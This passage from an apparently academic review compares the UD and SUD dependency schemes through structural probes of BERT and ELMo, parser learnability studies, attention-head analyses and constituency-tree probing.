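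UD doesn't lead SUD in the lowest layers, although the target trees are the same at every layer. If UD heads were simply easier to guess from the words themselves, UD should also lead in ELMo's lowest layer, which uses no context, but on average it doesn't. This is less of a problem for an explanation based on tree shape. SUD's shorter links give it a higher baseline with a probe that does little more than join neighbouring words, and that advantage could hide a penalty for tall trees in the lower layers.

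The average also covers very different languages. The table compares the preferences that Kulmizev and colleagues report with the differences between their UD and SUD treebanks. It orders the languages by how much taller their trees are under SUD. "Noun-verb links" have a noun or verb at each end, and their column shows how many percentage points more common they are in UD. A dash marks a language whose preference the paper does not discuss individually.

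| Language | Extra height under SUD (links) | Extra dependency length under UD (words) | Extra noun-verb links under UD (points) | Adpositions | Reported preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3.78 | 0.41 | 21 | 25% | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Hindi | 3.16 | 0.39 | 16 | 22% | UD |
| Arabic | 2.62 | 0.25 | 13 | 15% | – |
| Chinese | 2.26 | −0.02 | 7 | 5% | UD, 51 to 46 |
| Hebrew | 2.23 | 0.23 | 14 | 14% | UD |
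| Italian | 2.07 | 0.18 | 13 | 14% | UD, by 10 points or more |
| English | 1.63 | 0.19 | 8 | 8% | – |
| Swedish | 1.52 | 0.16 | 12 | 12% | – |
| Russian | 1.03 | 0.15 | 9 | 10% | UD, 71 to 69 |
| Finnish | 0.80 | 0.07 | 5 | 2% | SUD in some layers, unclear overall |
| Basque | 0.69 | 0.09 | 9 | 2% | SUD |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.09 | 3 | 3% | contradictory |
| Korean | 0.21 | 0.03 | 1 | 2% | unclear |

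UD's clear wins are all in the upper half of the table. SUD leads for Basque, Finnish and Turkish, which are near the bottom. These three languages use word endings to express much of what English expresses with separate function words. SUD's lead is largest in BERT's first four and last two layers. In layers 7 and 8, where the probes work best, it is only small for Basque and Turkish and almost gone for Finnish.

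Kulmizev and colleagues are inconsistent about Turkish. They list it among the three exceptions to UD's lead and say in their conclusion that it shows no clear preference, but in a passage on treebank size they give its scores as 52 for UD and 43 for SUD. A nine-point lead for UD would put Turkish close to Italian and Japanese, even though its trees are barely taller under SUD than under UD. The 43 is probably a misprint for 53, which would give SUD the slight lead they describe elsewhere. They plot the scores for each language rather than tabulating them, so readers cannot check the figure from the text alone, and Turkish is poor evidence for either scheme until someone repeats the measurement.

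### Errors by word class, sentence length and depth

Kulmizev and colleagues also broke down the scores for the weighted averages by the dependent's part of speech. UD scores higher for nearly every class in both models. SUD is slightly ahead only for pronouns and, in ELMo, for verbs and a rare leftover category. The gaps are widest for function words: adpositions, auxiliaries, subordinating conjunctions, particles and determiners.

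Part of this gap is unsurprising. Deciding where to attach a prepositional phrase is hard, and it means choosing a head for the preposition under SUD and for the noun under UD. UD should therefore lose on nouns roughly what it gains on prepositions, but Kulmizev and colleagues found no such loss, apart from the tiny one on pronouns.

That is odd, because SUD gives a noun in a prepositional phrase a very easy head, the preposition just before it. The worked example suggests that this advantage could be lost when the distance probe finds the link but a small error in depth rules it out. Kulmizev and colleagues did not score the distance probe on its own. An undirected score (UUAS) for each scheme would be enough to show how often this happens.

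The gap on determiners is the most informative of these results because UD and SUD both attach a determiner to its noun, yet the SUD probe still does worse. This counts against the idea that UD wins only because its heads are easier to guess. The SUD probe must fit worse across the whole sentence, which causes errors even on links where the schemes agree. This could happen because SUD's taller trees are harder to reproduce with distances and depths, or because BERT's activations are arranged more like UD trees.

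Probes are equally accurate under UD and SUD on sentences of up to ten words, but accuracy falls faster under SUD in longer sentences. SUD probes are slightly better at finding the root and the words directly below it, though their accuracy falls more steeply than that of UD probes as words get further from the root.

SUD's scores fall more steeply than UD's with distance from the root, which suggests that depth alone doesn't explain why SUD scores lower overall. If it did, the two schemes would score equally well at any given depth, and SUD would score lower only because more of its words are deep. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the words at a given depth differ between the schemes. SUD's deeper levels contain many nouns from prepositional phrases, such as *room* in the example, that UD places near the top, and those nouns may be hard for other reasons.

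### Tree height and its rivals

Kulmizev and colleagues explain UD's lead mainly by the greater height of SUD trees. Across the 13 languages, the increase in height from UD to SUD correlates with UD's lead in UAS at 0.82 (p < 0.001). The estimate is imprecise because there are so few languages, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.94. They found a similar pattern within languages. In languages where UD leads clearly, sentences tend to have both a taller tree under SUD and a better score under UD than under SUD. In Basque, Finnish, Turkish and Korean, most sentences show little or no difference in height or score.

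However, height also measures how much the two annotations differ. The UD and SUD trees of Korean are nearly identical because its annotators left many function words attached to content words, so no theory would predict a large gap between the scores. In Japanese, which has many postpositions, the trees differ a great deal. If BERT's activations linked content words directly, as UD does, UD's lead would be largest in the languages with the most function words, which are also the languages whose trees gain the most height under SUD. The correlation with height would then appear even if height had no effect of its own.

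In the table, the extra height under SUD correlates at 0.89 with the extra noun-verb links under UD. With a correlation this high, thirteen languages are too few to separate the two explanations. A proper test has to use a shape-matched control, which holds height constant while changing the grammar.

Dependency length is a weaker candidate explanation for UD's lead than height. Kulmizev and colleagues found no significant correlation between the difference in length and the difference in UAS, and concluded that length doesn't affect the result. That conclusion is a little too strong. In their treebanks, the difference in height correlates at 0.79 with the difference in length and at 0.82 with UD's lead, so the correlation between length and UD's lead must be at least 0.3. With 13 languages, a correlation below 0.55 isn't significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a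 moderate relation.

The data separate the effects of tree height and dependency length mainly because they include Chinese. Chinese trees are much taller under SUD but their dependencies are no shorter, and UD leads by five points, as expected if height explains the lead. Without Chinese, the correlation between the differences in height and length rises to 0.97. A better reason to doubt that length explains the lead is that UD has longer dependencies, which are harder for probes, so length should lower UD's scores relative to SUD's.

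Kulmizev and colleagues speculate that Basque leans towards SUD because auxiliaries, which make up 13% of its words, have a crucial role in its grammar. In *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), Kulmizev and Nivre, who both worked on the study, call it preliminary and "a cautionary tale in tree-based probing". They attribute the preferences for UD or SUD to a complex interaction between tree height, probe type, annotation choices such as tokenization, and morphology. This is more modest than the 2020 paper's claim that the syntactic information in BERT and ELMo fits UD better for most languages.

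### Treebank size and fine-tuned parsers

Because the treebanks differ in size by a factor of 13, Kulmizev and colleagues cut each one to 3,664 sentences, the size of the Turkish treebank, and trained the probes again. Scores fell at some layers for the largest treebanks, but only slightly on the whole, and the differences between UD and SUD stayed almost the same. Size could not have produced the lead by itself, because both schemes always had the same sentences within a language. It could only have distorted the comparison between languages, and the control showed no such distortion.

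As their other control, they tested whether SUD trees are harder to parse. They trained UDify, a parser built on multilingual BERT, on each scheme. It scored 89.9 UAS for UD and 89.6 for SUD, and 86.5 LAS for UD and 86.8 for SUD. Neither difference is significant. This seems to rule out SUD trees being less predictable from the text, at least for a strong parser trained on a full treebank.

The parser's equal scores on UD and SUD don't show where the probe's preference for UD comes from, because the parser differs from the probe in two ways. First, training the parser fine-tunes BERT, meaning that it changes BERT's own weights. If BERT's activations originally had a layout closer to UD, fine-tuning on SUD could rearrange them until the difference was gone. Second, the parser scores each candidate head directly and doesn't have to reproduce tree distances or depths, so a tall tree doesn't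 put it at a disadvantage. We would therefore expect equal scores whether BERT itself favoured UD or only the probe did.

Training a different probe on frozen activations would separate these possibilities better. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that learns a linear map to identify each word's head without matching depths, but they trained it only on UD. If UD kept its lead with such a probe, the depth probe could not be responsible for that lead. Other studies have compared head conventions using parsers, but their results depend on the parser.

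Kulmizev and colleagues also report that, at nearly every layer of BERT, the probe tends to do well on the same languages as the parser, and that this correlation is stronger for UD than for SUD. They take this as indirect support for their finding. But a height penalty would also weaken the correlation under SUD, because it would lower the SUD probe's scores much more in some languages than in others without affecting the parser.

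### Evidence from later models

There seems to be no published replication of the UD-SUD comparison on a decoder, the type of model that predicts each word from the words before it and underlies today's large language models. The closest study to a replication also uses multilingual BERT, and it does not test SUD. In *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) rebuilt the directed probe from the description of its algorithm and ran it on a newer release of the same 13 treebanks. Their probe averaged about 70 UAS on UD trees, so the method works when other researchers implement it.

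They also built a probe that doesn't use depth. It identifies the root from its predicted relation label, then grows the tree outward by repeatedly adding the word nearest to the tree so far. That probe scored about 67 UAS, three points lower. A wrong depth can't rule out a link in this procedure, because only the choice of root determines direction. Running it on SUD trees would be an easy way to find out how much of UD's lead comes from the depth probe.

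Deep links remain difficult in larger models. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) probed two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, as well as BERT-large. They used the structural probe and the polar probe, an extension that also encodes the direction and label of each link in the angle of a vector. On ordinary English sentences with UD trees, accuracy fell as the two words got farther apart and as the head got deeper in the tree. At a depth of 10, the trained probe did about as badly as an untrained baseline that uses the raw activations. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy.

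Long links and deep links often occur in the same complicated sentences, so Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 artificial ones to pull them apart:

- In *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, the adverbs lengthen the link between subject and verb without adding a clause. A distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy on that link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- In *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves*, each subject is equally far from its verb, but each clause is deeper than the last. Accuracy fell with depth and then partly recovered at the end of the sentence.
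- In *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*, the inner clauses are deeper but their subjects and verbs are closer together. Accuracy rose towards the inside, so distance outweighed depth.

SUD trees are deeper than UD trees, which should make probing harder, but their links are shorter, which should make it easier. Distance had the stronger effect in the artificial sentences, but the schemes differ much less in link length than in tree height. In the 13 treebanks, SUD shortens the average link by less than a fifth of a word and adds about 1.7 links to the height of the tree. A probe on Mistral-7B would plausibly show the same lead for UD, for the same reason, but this remains a prediction because Diego-Simón and colleagues trained only on UD.

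They add that the probe itself may cause some of these failures. Most links in the training treebank join neighbouring words, which could teach the probe to favour such links, and if a model encodes syntax along a curved surface, a linear probe will distort it. They also found a surprisingly basic error in sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*, where the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns and often lost the link between the preposition and its noun. UD and SUD both contain that link and disagree only about its direction, so switching to SUD would not obviously fix the problem.

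The effect of distance also varies with the grammatical relation. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each relation separately in five models, including the decoders GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B. On average, accuracy drops steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off, which limits what SUD can gain from shorter links. In the example sentence, the verb's link to the prepositional phrase is five words long under UD and still three under SUD.

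Vigneaux and colleagues also found that probes do worse on a relation when its heads vary more in meaning, measured by the spread of the heads' word vectors. This could favour SUD, where many nouns depend on one of a few dozen prepositions and many subjects on one of a few auxiliaries, so those relations should be comparatively easy to probe. However, the study did not compare schemes, and its trees mix the two conventions. Prepositions govern their nouns, as in SUD, while auxiliaries depend on their verbs, as in UD.

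Other recent studies cover many more models but use only UD. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies UD-trained probes to 13 models. Agarwal and colleagues tested 32 models, with up to eight billion parameters, on UD trees produced by an automatic parser. They found no significant relation between a model's score on any of their three syntactic probes and its grammatical ability, measured by how often it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. So even if probes recover UD better than SUD from a current decoder, that result alone would be little evidence of how well the model handles grammar.

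## Changing which word counts as the head

UD and SUD differ in several head conventions at once, so a gap between their scores can't be traced to any one of them. A cleaner experiment changes only one convention. Parsing researchers were running such experiments years before anyone probed BERT. Their results are mostly the opposite of the structural probe's, because several constructions were easier to learn with the function word as head.

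The table starts from the UD tree for *The dog has chased the cat from the room* and shows how much a single change can affect the distances between words, which are the structural probe's targets. The last column counts the word pairs whose distance changes.

| Convention changed | Tree height | Total link length | Undirected links changed (of 8) | Target distances changed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
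| None (UD) | 2 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Preposition as head | 3 | 13 | 1 | 18 |
| Auxiliary as head | 3 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Both (SUD) | 4 | 12 | 2 | 24 |

Making *from* the head replaces one link and changes half of the target distances. The auxiliary row assumes that the subject, *dog*, attaches to *has* when *has* becomes the root. If *dog* stayed attached to *chased*, their link would pass over *has*, which isn't below either of them in the tree. A tree with such a link is called non-projective, and many parsers need special methods to produce one.

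### Six constructions and five parsers

The most systematic study of single conventions is Schwartz, Abend and Rappoport's *Learnability-based Syntactic Annotation Design* (2012). They took six English constructions with two possible heads each, which gives 64 annotation schemes. For each construction, 32 pairs of schemes differ only in which word is its head. They trained five parsers on *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank and recorded which scheme in each pair got the higher UAS. The parsers did not use a pretrained language model, so they learned syntax only from the trees.

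| Construction | Head that won more often | Pairs won out of 32, lowest and highest parser | Average gain in UAS, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition or subordinator and its complement | preposition or subordinator | 32–32 | 0.9–2.6 |
| Two conjuncts and a conjunction | a conjunct | 32–32 | 0.9–2.1 |
| Determiner and noun | noun | 24–32 | 0.2–1.6 |
| Modal and verb (*can come*) | modal | 15–32 | – |
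| Sequence of nouns (*John Doe*) | leftmost noun | 12–32 | – |
| *to* and infinitive | no clear winner | 16–25 for *to* | – |

The counts are rounded, and a dash marks constructions for which Schwartz and colleagues give no average gain because the parsers disagreed. A second measure, the amount of training data a parser needs to reach a fixed accuracy, gave similar but weaker results. Combining the three clear winners gives roughly the sum of their separate gains. The gap between the best and worst of the 64 schemes ranged from 2.5 to 8.3 points, depending on the parser.

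One scheme performed best under every parser and both measures. It treats the preposition, the modal and *to* as heads, but keeps the noun above its determiner and a conjunct above the conjunction. SUD, which appeared six years later, makes the same five choices. The results therefore favor some function words as heads, but not determiners or conjunctions.

The study also tested only some auxiliaries. It included modals but not *have* and *be*, because the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech tags don't separate those auxiliaries from other verbs. It therefore didn't cover phrases like *has chased*, where UD and SUD differ most visibly.

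The choice of head can affect a parser's accuracy even though either tree can be computed from the other. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence *He is sure about everyone*. If *everyone* is the head of *about everyone*, the parser has to attach it to the adjective *sure*. Adjectives hardly ever have nouns as dependents, so a parser that relies on parts of speech will avoid that link. If *about* is the head, the parser has to attach a preposition to an adjective, which is common. One of their parsers missed the link under the first analysis but made no mistakes under the second.

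That is a case of one scheme's heads being easier to guess, and they tested how far guessing goes with a measure that involves no parser:

$$\text{predictability}=-H(\mathrm{Pa}(x)\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a word's part of speech, and $\mathrm{Pa}(x)$ is the part of speech of its head and the side the head is on. Predictability is high when $x$ nearly determines $\mathrm{Pa}(x)$. It favoured the same option as the parsers in the three clear constructions, but for modals it strongly favoured the main verb as head, against the trend among the parsers.

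Rankings of all 64 schemes by predictability correlated with the parsers' rankings at 0.38 to 0.66 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order). The parsers' rankings correlated with one another at 0.67 on average. Word class therefore accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it.

### Converting the output back

Schwartz and colleagues scored each parser against the scheme it was trained on, as Kulmizev and colleagues later did with their probes. Anyone who wants better UD trees needs a stricter comparison. This involves converting the training trees to function heads, training the parser on them, converting its output back to UD, and scoring every parser against the same UD trees.

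Silveira and Manning (2015), in *Does Universal Dependencies need a parsing representation?*, did both kinds of scoring on an English treebank of web text. They used MaltParser, which builds the tree step by step as it moves through the sentence. For each of four constructions, they tried three versions, which differ in how many of the content word's other dependents move to the function word. The table shows the version in which only dependents to the left of the function word move. Scores are LAS, and the parser trained directly on UD got 84.69.

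| Function word made head | Scored against its own scheme | Converted back and scored against UD |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 85.21 | 84.84 |
| Preposition | 85.31 | 84.91 |
| Copula | 85.31 | 84.53 |
| Subordinator | 84.94 | 84.89 |

The first three scores in the middle column are significantly better than the baseline, but no score in the right-hand column is. Across all twelve versions, every significant difference after conversion was a loss.

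Converting a parse to UD multiplies its errors. In *It is a terrorist organization plain and simple*, the parser trained with copulas as heads wrongly analyzed *plain and simple* as the predicate, but it correctly made *is* the root and *It* the subject of *is*. UD requires the predicate to be the root and the head of the subject, so conversion gave both roles to *plain* and made two more heads wrong. Copulas lost the most in the conversion, 0.78 points in the version shown, while subordinators lost 0.05.

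A higher score for function heads may come partly from how such schemes count mistakes, since an error below a function word doesn't affect the links above it. The structural probe's sensitivity to misjudged depths creates the opposite bias, against function heads. Neither bias reflects what a model has learned about grammar.

The other two versions show that seemingly trivial details can matter a lot. When Silveira and Manning made auxiliaries heads and moved nothing else, the share of non-projective links rose from 5% to 42%, and the parser's advantage disappeared. They also found that the settings an automatic tuning tool recommended for a scheme were never the best ones for that scheme, so they tried all thirteen recommended configurations on every version of the data. An experimenter who kept one default configuration throughout could easily have measured how well those settings suited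 each version.

*Multilingual Back-and-Forth Conversion between Content and Function Head for Easy Dependency Parsing* (Kohita, Noji and Matsumoto, 2017) reports a better result from the same method. Converting, training and converting back consistently improved LAS across languages, particularly on links such as nominal modifiers. This contradicts Silveira and Manning's result less than it seems to. Prepositions matter in nominal modifiers, and Silveira and Manning also gained 0.22 points there after conversion, although a single test set of 25,000 words was too small to confirm the gain.

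The plain structural probe is not enough for convert-back scoring, because the conversion uses labels to find the content word that belongs to each function word, and the probe predicts no labels. The scoring would require either a labelled probe, like the one Müller-Eberstein and colleagues built, or a rule that guesses the labels from parts of speech.

A study that converts UD automatically has another limit, because it tests function heads without some of the information they could carry. UD attaches *at the time* and *with red hair* to the same word in *She was just a little girl at the time* and *She was just a little girl with red hair*. With the copula as head, the first phrase belongs on *was* and the second on *girl*. Silveira and Manning point out that a program can't always recover such a distinction from UD structure, though an annotator who draws function-head trees by hand can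 include it.

### Whole schemes and types of parser

By 2021 enough treebanks existed in both UD and SUD to compare the complete schemes. Tuora, Przepiórkowski and Leczkowski (2021), in *Comparing Learnability of Two Dependency Schemes*, trained five parsers on 21 treebanks in 18 languages, nearly all of them Indo-European. They compared UAS and LAS for each parser on each treebank, and SUD scored higher in 146 of the 210 comparisons. At p < 0.001, 46 significant differences favoured SUD and 12 favoured UD.

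| Parser | Type | Significant differences for SUD and for UD | Mean lead of SUD in UAS | Mean lead of SUD in LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDPipe | transition-based | 4 and 4 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| UUParser | transition-based | 6 and 4 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| COMBO | graph-based | 8 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| UUParser | graph-based | 14 and 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Mate | graph-based | 14 and 1 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

A transition-based parser works through the sentence and decides at each step whether to link the current words. A graph-based parser scores every possible link and then looks for the best complete tree. UUParser has a version of each type, and SUD's advantage is clear only in the graph-based one, so the
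type of parser itself seems to matter.

The direction is surprising because SUD has shorter links, which Silveira and Manning thought helped their transition-based parser with prepositions. But SUD also has more non-projective trees, about 3.5 times as many on average in these treebanks. For UDPipe, UD's lead in UAS tended to be larger where SUD added more of these trees (a correlation of magnitude 0.50). Transition-based parsers plausibly gain from the short links and lose about as much on the non-projective trees.

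This pattern doesn't always hold, however. Tuora and colleagues summarise work from 2006 and 2007 in which making auxiliaries heads brought a small gain with the transition-based MaltParser and none with a graph-based parser.

Which scheme scores higher also depends on the language, and language family predicts this poorly. SUD scored higher for English under all five parsers, by 2.15 points of LAS with Mate. UD scored higher for German in nearly every comparison, by 1.96 points of UAS with UDPipe. Results for Czech leaned towards UD, while those for Russian strongly favoured SUD.

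In *Universal Dependencies are hard to parse* (2017), Rehbein, Steen and colleagues had already found that altering individual UD decisions had uneven effects. According to Tuora and colleagues, the 15 languages in that study benefited to very different degrees, and results for Turkish got worse with all three parsers. Tuora and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment by de Lhoneux and Nivre, who used MaltParser on 24 languages and found that verb groups were easier to learn with the main verb as head. Schwartz and colleagues found the opposite trend for English modals.

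Rehbein and colleagues link the difficulty of UD to its content-word heads, which lengthen dependencies in nearly all treebanks and, in many languages, make it harder to predict whether a head comes before or after its dependent. Tuora and colleagues could not confirm that either effect explains the differences between UD and SUD. For head direction, this may only mean that it is about equally predictable in the two schemes.

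SUD uses fewer labels, 25 against 36 in an English treebank after merging language-specific subtypes, and its lead in UAS tended to be larger for treebanks whose labels it simplified more. This correlation was significant for four of the five parsers. Tuora and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that function heads as such are easier to learn. The correlation with labels also removes some of the apparent conflict with the structural probe's results, since the probe doesn't use labels and can't benefit from a simpler set.

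Tree depth is the most useful comparison with the probing results. In probing, UD's lead correlated at 0.82 with the extra height of SUD trees. Tuora and colleagues computed the corresponding correlations for parsers, using average depth instead of height. For UAS, these are in the same direction but only 0.20 to 0.41, and none is significant. For LAS, most are in the opposite direction.

SUD trees were taller in all 21 treebanks, and the parsers did at least as well on them. This gives limited support to the suspicion that tall trees are mainly a problem for the structural probe, because the sample lacks languages like Japanese and Hindi, where the two schemes differ most in height.

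All these parsers either predate the general use of pretrained models in parsing or did not use one. When Kulmizev and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT as a parser, the difference between the schemes almost disappeared. SUD's advantage may therefore be limited to parsers that have to learn syntax from a treebank alone.

### Function heads in a 2026 benchmark

In *AfriSUD*, a newer treebank collection, Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026) annotated nine African languages in SUD, with native speakers drawing or correcting the trees. They argue that SUD suits these languages because many have free-standing markers of tense, aspect and mood, which SUD can treat as heads. They trained and tested every system on SUD only, so the collection offers no evidence that models handle SUD better or worse than UD.

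It does show how current language models handle function heads when asked for a tree. Without examples in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right head for 66% of words overall, but for 39% of the complements of auxiliaries. In Naija, a creole spoken in Nigeria, SUD attaches each auxiliary in a sequence such as *don … dey … fit … go* to the one before it, and the model tended to flatten this chain. In Yoruba sentences with the focus marker *ni*, the model made the main verb the root, whereas the annotators had put the verb below *ni*.

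The model puts the main verb at the top, as UD does, but it may be reproducing a habit of annotators rather than showing how it organises sentences. UD is the better-known scheme, so the model has probably seen far more UD trees than SUD trees in its training text. The effect of examples also supports this explanation. GPT-5.2 rose from 40% of heads right to 67% after five annotated sentences, which are unlikely to have taught it much Yoruba or Wolof grammar but could have taught it what kind of tree to draw.

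The examples helped less with the complements of auxiliaries, which Buzaaba and colleagues report remained difficult. Since rules convert SUD into UD, someone could easily prompt the same models for both analyses of the same sentences.

### Links in BERT's attention

Parsers have been trained on syntactic trees, and prompted models may have been, so evidence about what a model learns from plain text has to come from inside the pretrained model. One source is its attention. BERT's attention mechanism consists of many small units called attention heads, which are different from syntactic heads; the smaller BERT has 144 of them. For each word, an attention head distributes weight over the words of the sentence. A researcher can treat the link from each word to the one with the most weight as a prediction and compare it with a treebank, without training a probe.

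In their 2019 paper *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues compared BERT's attention heads with dependency annotations for English. No single attention head came close to reproducing whole trees, but some matched one relation very well. One attention head identified possessives with about 80% accuracy, though it treated *'s* as the dependent, while the standard annotation treats the possessor noun as the dependent.

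In a phrase like *the dog's owner*, the treebank attaches *dog* to *owner* and *'s* to *dog*. The attention head instead connected *'s* with *owner*. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct and took such disagreements as a sign that BERT's syntactic behaviour is a by-product of its training rather than a copy of a human design.

If *'s* were the head of *the dog's*, we would expect the link from *'s* to *owner*. So the case fits the function-head analysis, as prepositions do in the parsing studies. It's only a small piece of evidence, because Clark and colleagues looked for the best of 144 attention heads for each relation and allowed either word to attend to the other, and an attention link has no grammatical direction. Another attention head linked prepositions to their objects, but both schemes contain that link, so it can't favour either.

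In *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (2020), Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček found that attention heads and UD relations often don't match one to one, since several attention heads can share a relation and a single attention head can cover several. Before extracting trees from the attention weights, they changed some UD conventions to match the attention heads more closely. Among other changes, they made the copula a syntactic head and attached each conjunct to the one before it instead of the first. Both changes bring the trees closer to SUD.

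Some of the improvement in match after changes like these is guaranteed, because the researchers chose the changes by looking at the attention heads. The starting point also introduces a bias, since a study that begins with UD and notes where BERT departs from it can only collect evidence against UD. Testing whether BERT's attention is closer to SUD overall would require also starting with SUD and counting BERT's departures from it.

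### Easy to learn and already learned

On copulas, results from the parser that Silveira and Manning trained and from BERT's attention heads both favour the function word as head. The structural probe's results conflict with these. On English-like languages, it tends to recover UD better than SUD from the same kind of model whose attention heads seem closer to SUD.

Reading a link off an attention head only requires one word to stand out among the others, whereas the structural probe has to fit the whole tree. If UD's lead in probing comes largely from its flat trees, the findings don't conflict, because BERT could connect words much as SUD does in places and still yield better probe scores for UD. If the lead reflects how BERT arranges content words, the vectors and the attention weights carry different structure. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

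Turkish illustrates why results from parsers don't transfer to pretrained models. Parsers did worse on it with function heads, according to Tuora and colleagues' summary, while the structural probe seems to lean slightly towards SUD. The example is shaky because the probe scores for Turkish contradict each other, but such a difference would not be surprising. A parser's score depends on how quickly it can learn a convention from a few thousand annotated sentences. A pretrained model has never had to follow a convention, so its activations may suit one that a parser finds hard, or the reverse.

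A parser's internal vectors can't stand in for a pretrained model's either. In a 2020 study of auxiliary constructions, De Lhoneux, Stymne and Nivre trained a neural parser on four languages and probed its vectors. They asked whether the parser stored the same information about agreement and transitivity for a nucleus like *has chased* as for *chased* on its own.

The parser did so only when the researchers added a component that combines the vectors of a head and its dependents as the tree grows. They also compared trees with the main verb as head and trees with the auxiliary as head. Such a parser learns the head convention in training, and with the added component, the convention also determines which word's vector receives information from the others. If information about the clause then turns up in the auxiliary's vector, the annotators' choice of head may be the reason.

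## Dependency trees against constituency trees

The choice of head also affects which phrases a dependency tree contains. A constituency tree makes this easy to check. In the style of the Penn Treebank, the constituency tree of *The dog has chased the cat from the room* looks like this:

```
S
├── NP  The dog
└── VP
    ├── has
    └── VP
        ├── chased
        ├── NP  the cat
        └── PP
            ├── from
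            └── NP  the room
```

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase. The tree has seven phrases, including the whole sentence.

### The phrases inside UD and SUD

In a dependency tree, each word that has dependents forms a phrase with all the words below it. The table lists the word that forms each phrase, or a dash if no word does.

| Phrase in the constituency tree | Word that yields it in UD | Word that yields it in SUD |
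|---|---|---|
| the whole sentence | *chased* | *has* |
| *The dog* | *dog* | *dog* |
| *has chased the cat from the room* | – | – |
| *chased the cat from the room* | – | *chased* |
| *the cat* | *cat* | *cat* |
| *from the room* | *room* | *from* |
| *the room* | – | *room* |

UD yields four of the seven phrases. SUD yields six, adding the inner verb phrase and the noun phrase inside the prepositional phrase. UD lacks these two because *has* and *from* are leaves, so everything they could combine with attaches directly to a content word. The choice of heads therefore affects which phrases a tree yields.

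Neither scheme yields the larger verb phrase, because all dependents of a word attach at the same level. In SUD, the subject and *chased* both depend on *has*, so any phrase that includes *has* also includes *dog*.

The two extra phrases also explain why SUD's tree for this sentence is four links high instead of two. Kulmizev and colleagues attributed SUD's lower probe scores mainly to its taller trees. If they are right, the structural probe gives lower scores to trees with more nesting, which is the structure constituency trees are meant to represent.

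Converting a constituency tree to a dependency tree requires a head rule for each kind of phrase. The rule picks one member of the phrase as its head, and that member's head word governs the head words of the other members. In the example, the rules for S and NP are uncontroversial. The rule for the outer verb phrase can pick *has* or the inner verb phrase, and the rule for the prepositional phrase can pick *from* or *the room*. These two choices give four possible dependency trees, including those of UD and SUD. The constituency tree therefore does not specify heads, but it matches SUD on which phrases exist.

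Many English dependency treebanks came from constituency treebanks in this way. Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on Stanford Dependencies, which de Marneffe, MacCartney and Manning introduced in 2006 with a method for generating dependencies from phrase-structure parses. So the two kinds of target are not independent. If an annotator put a prepositional phrase in the wrong place, both trees contain the mistake. And if fixed rules compute the dependency tree from the constituency tree, a higher probe score for the dependencies would have to mean that they are easier to extract, as with UD and SUD.

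### Phrase scores and attachment scores

An attachment score counts one decision per word. Constituency parsers can predict more or fewer phrases than the treebank has, so their usual score is bracketing F1. A predicted phrase is correct if it starts and ends at the right words and has the right label. With precision $P$, the share of predicted phrases that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of the treebank's phrases that the parser found,

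$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A mistake can cost very different amounts in the two units. Suppose a parser gets everything in the example right except the place of *from the room*:

| Where the parser puts *from the room* | UAS, UD | UAS, SUD | Bracketing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| with *cat*, as if the cat came from the room | 89% | 89% | 93% |
| in the outer verb phrase, beside *has* | 100% | 89% | 86% |

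In the first row, the constituency parser finds all seven phrases and adds a wrong one, *the cat from the room*. In the second row, it ends the inner verb phrase too early. The second mistake can't appear in a UD tree, because UD attaches *from the room* to *chased* either way. An F1 of 80 and a UAS of 80 are therefore not equally good results.

Another difficulty is that BERT has vectors for words but none for phrases. Researchers could still train a structural probe on constituency trees, because the number of links between two words is well defined there too, and the construction by Coenen and colleagues works for any tree. The studies that compare the formalisms used other methods.

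### Labelling phrases and links that the probe is given

In *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), the probe labels phrases and dependency relations but does not have to find the phrases or heads. For constituency, it receives the vectors of a known phrase, such as *is a global brand*, and predicts the phrase's type, here a verb phrase. For dependencies, it receives the vectors of a word and its head and predicts the relation between them. The probe combines the vectors inside each span into one and passes the result through a small two-layer network.

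They tested five frozen models and compared each with a baseline that used the closest available word vectors without context. The last two columns, computed from their F1 scores, give the share of the baseline's errors that context removed.

| Model | Constituents, baseline and full | Dependencies, baseline and full | Errors removed, constituents | Errors removed, dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
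| CoVe | 56.1, 81.6 | 75.0, 83.6 | 58% | 34% |
| ELMo | 69.1, 84.6 | 80.4, 93.9 | 50% | 69% |
| GPT | 65.1, 84.6 | 77.7, 94.1 | 56% | 74% |
| BERT-base | 68.4, 86.7 | 80.1, 95.1 | 58% | 75% |
| BERT-large | 69.0, 87.0 | 80.2, 95.4 | 58% | 77% |

Which formalism does better depends on the measure. On BERT-large, dependencies have the higher score and the larger share of errors removed, but constituents gain more points over the baseline (18.0 against 15.2). For CoVe, which was trained on English–German translation instead of language modelling, the order reverses in the last two columns.

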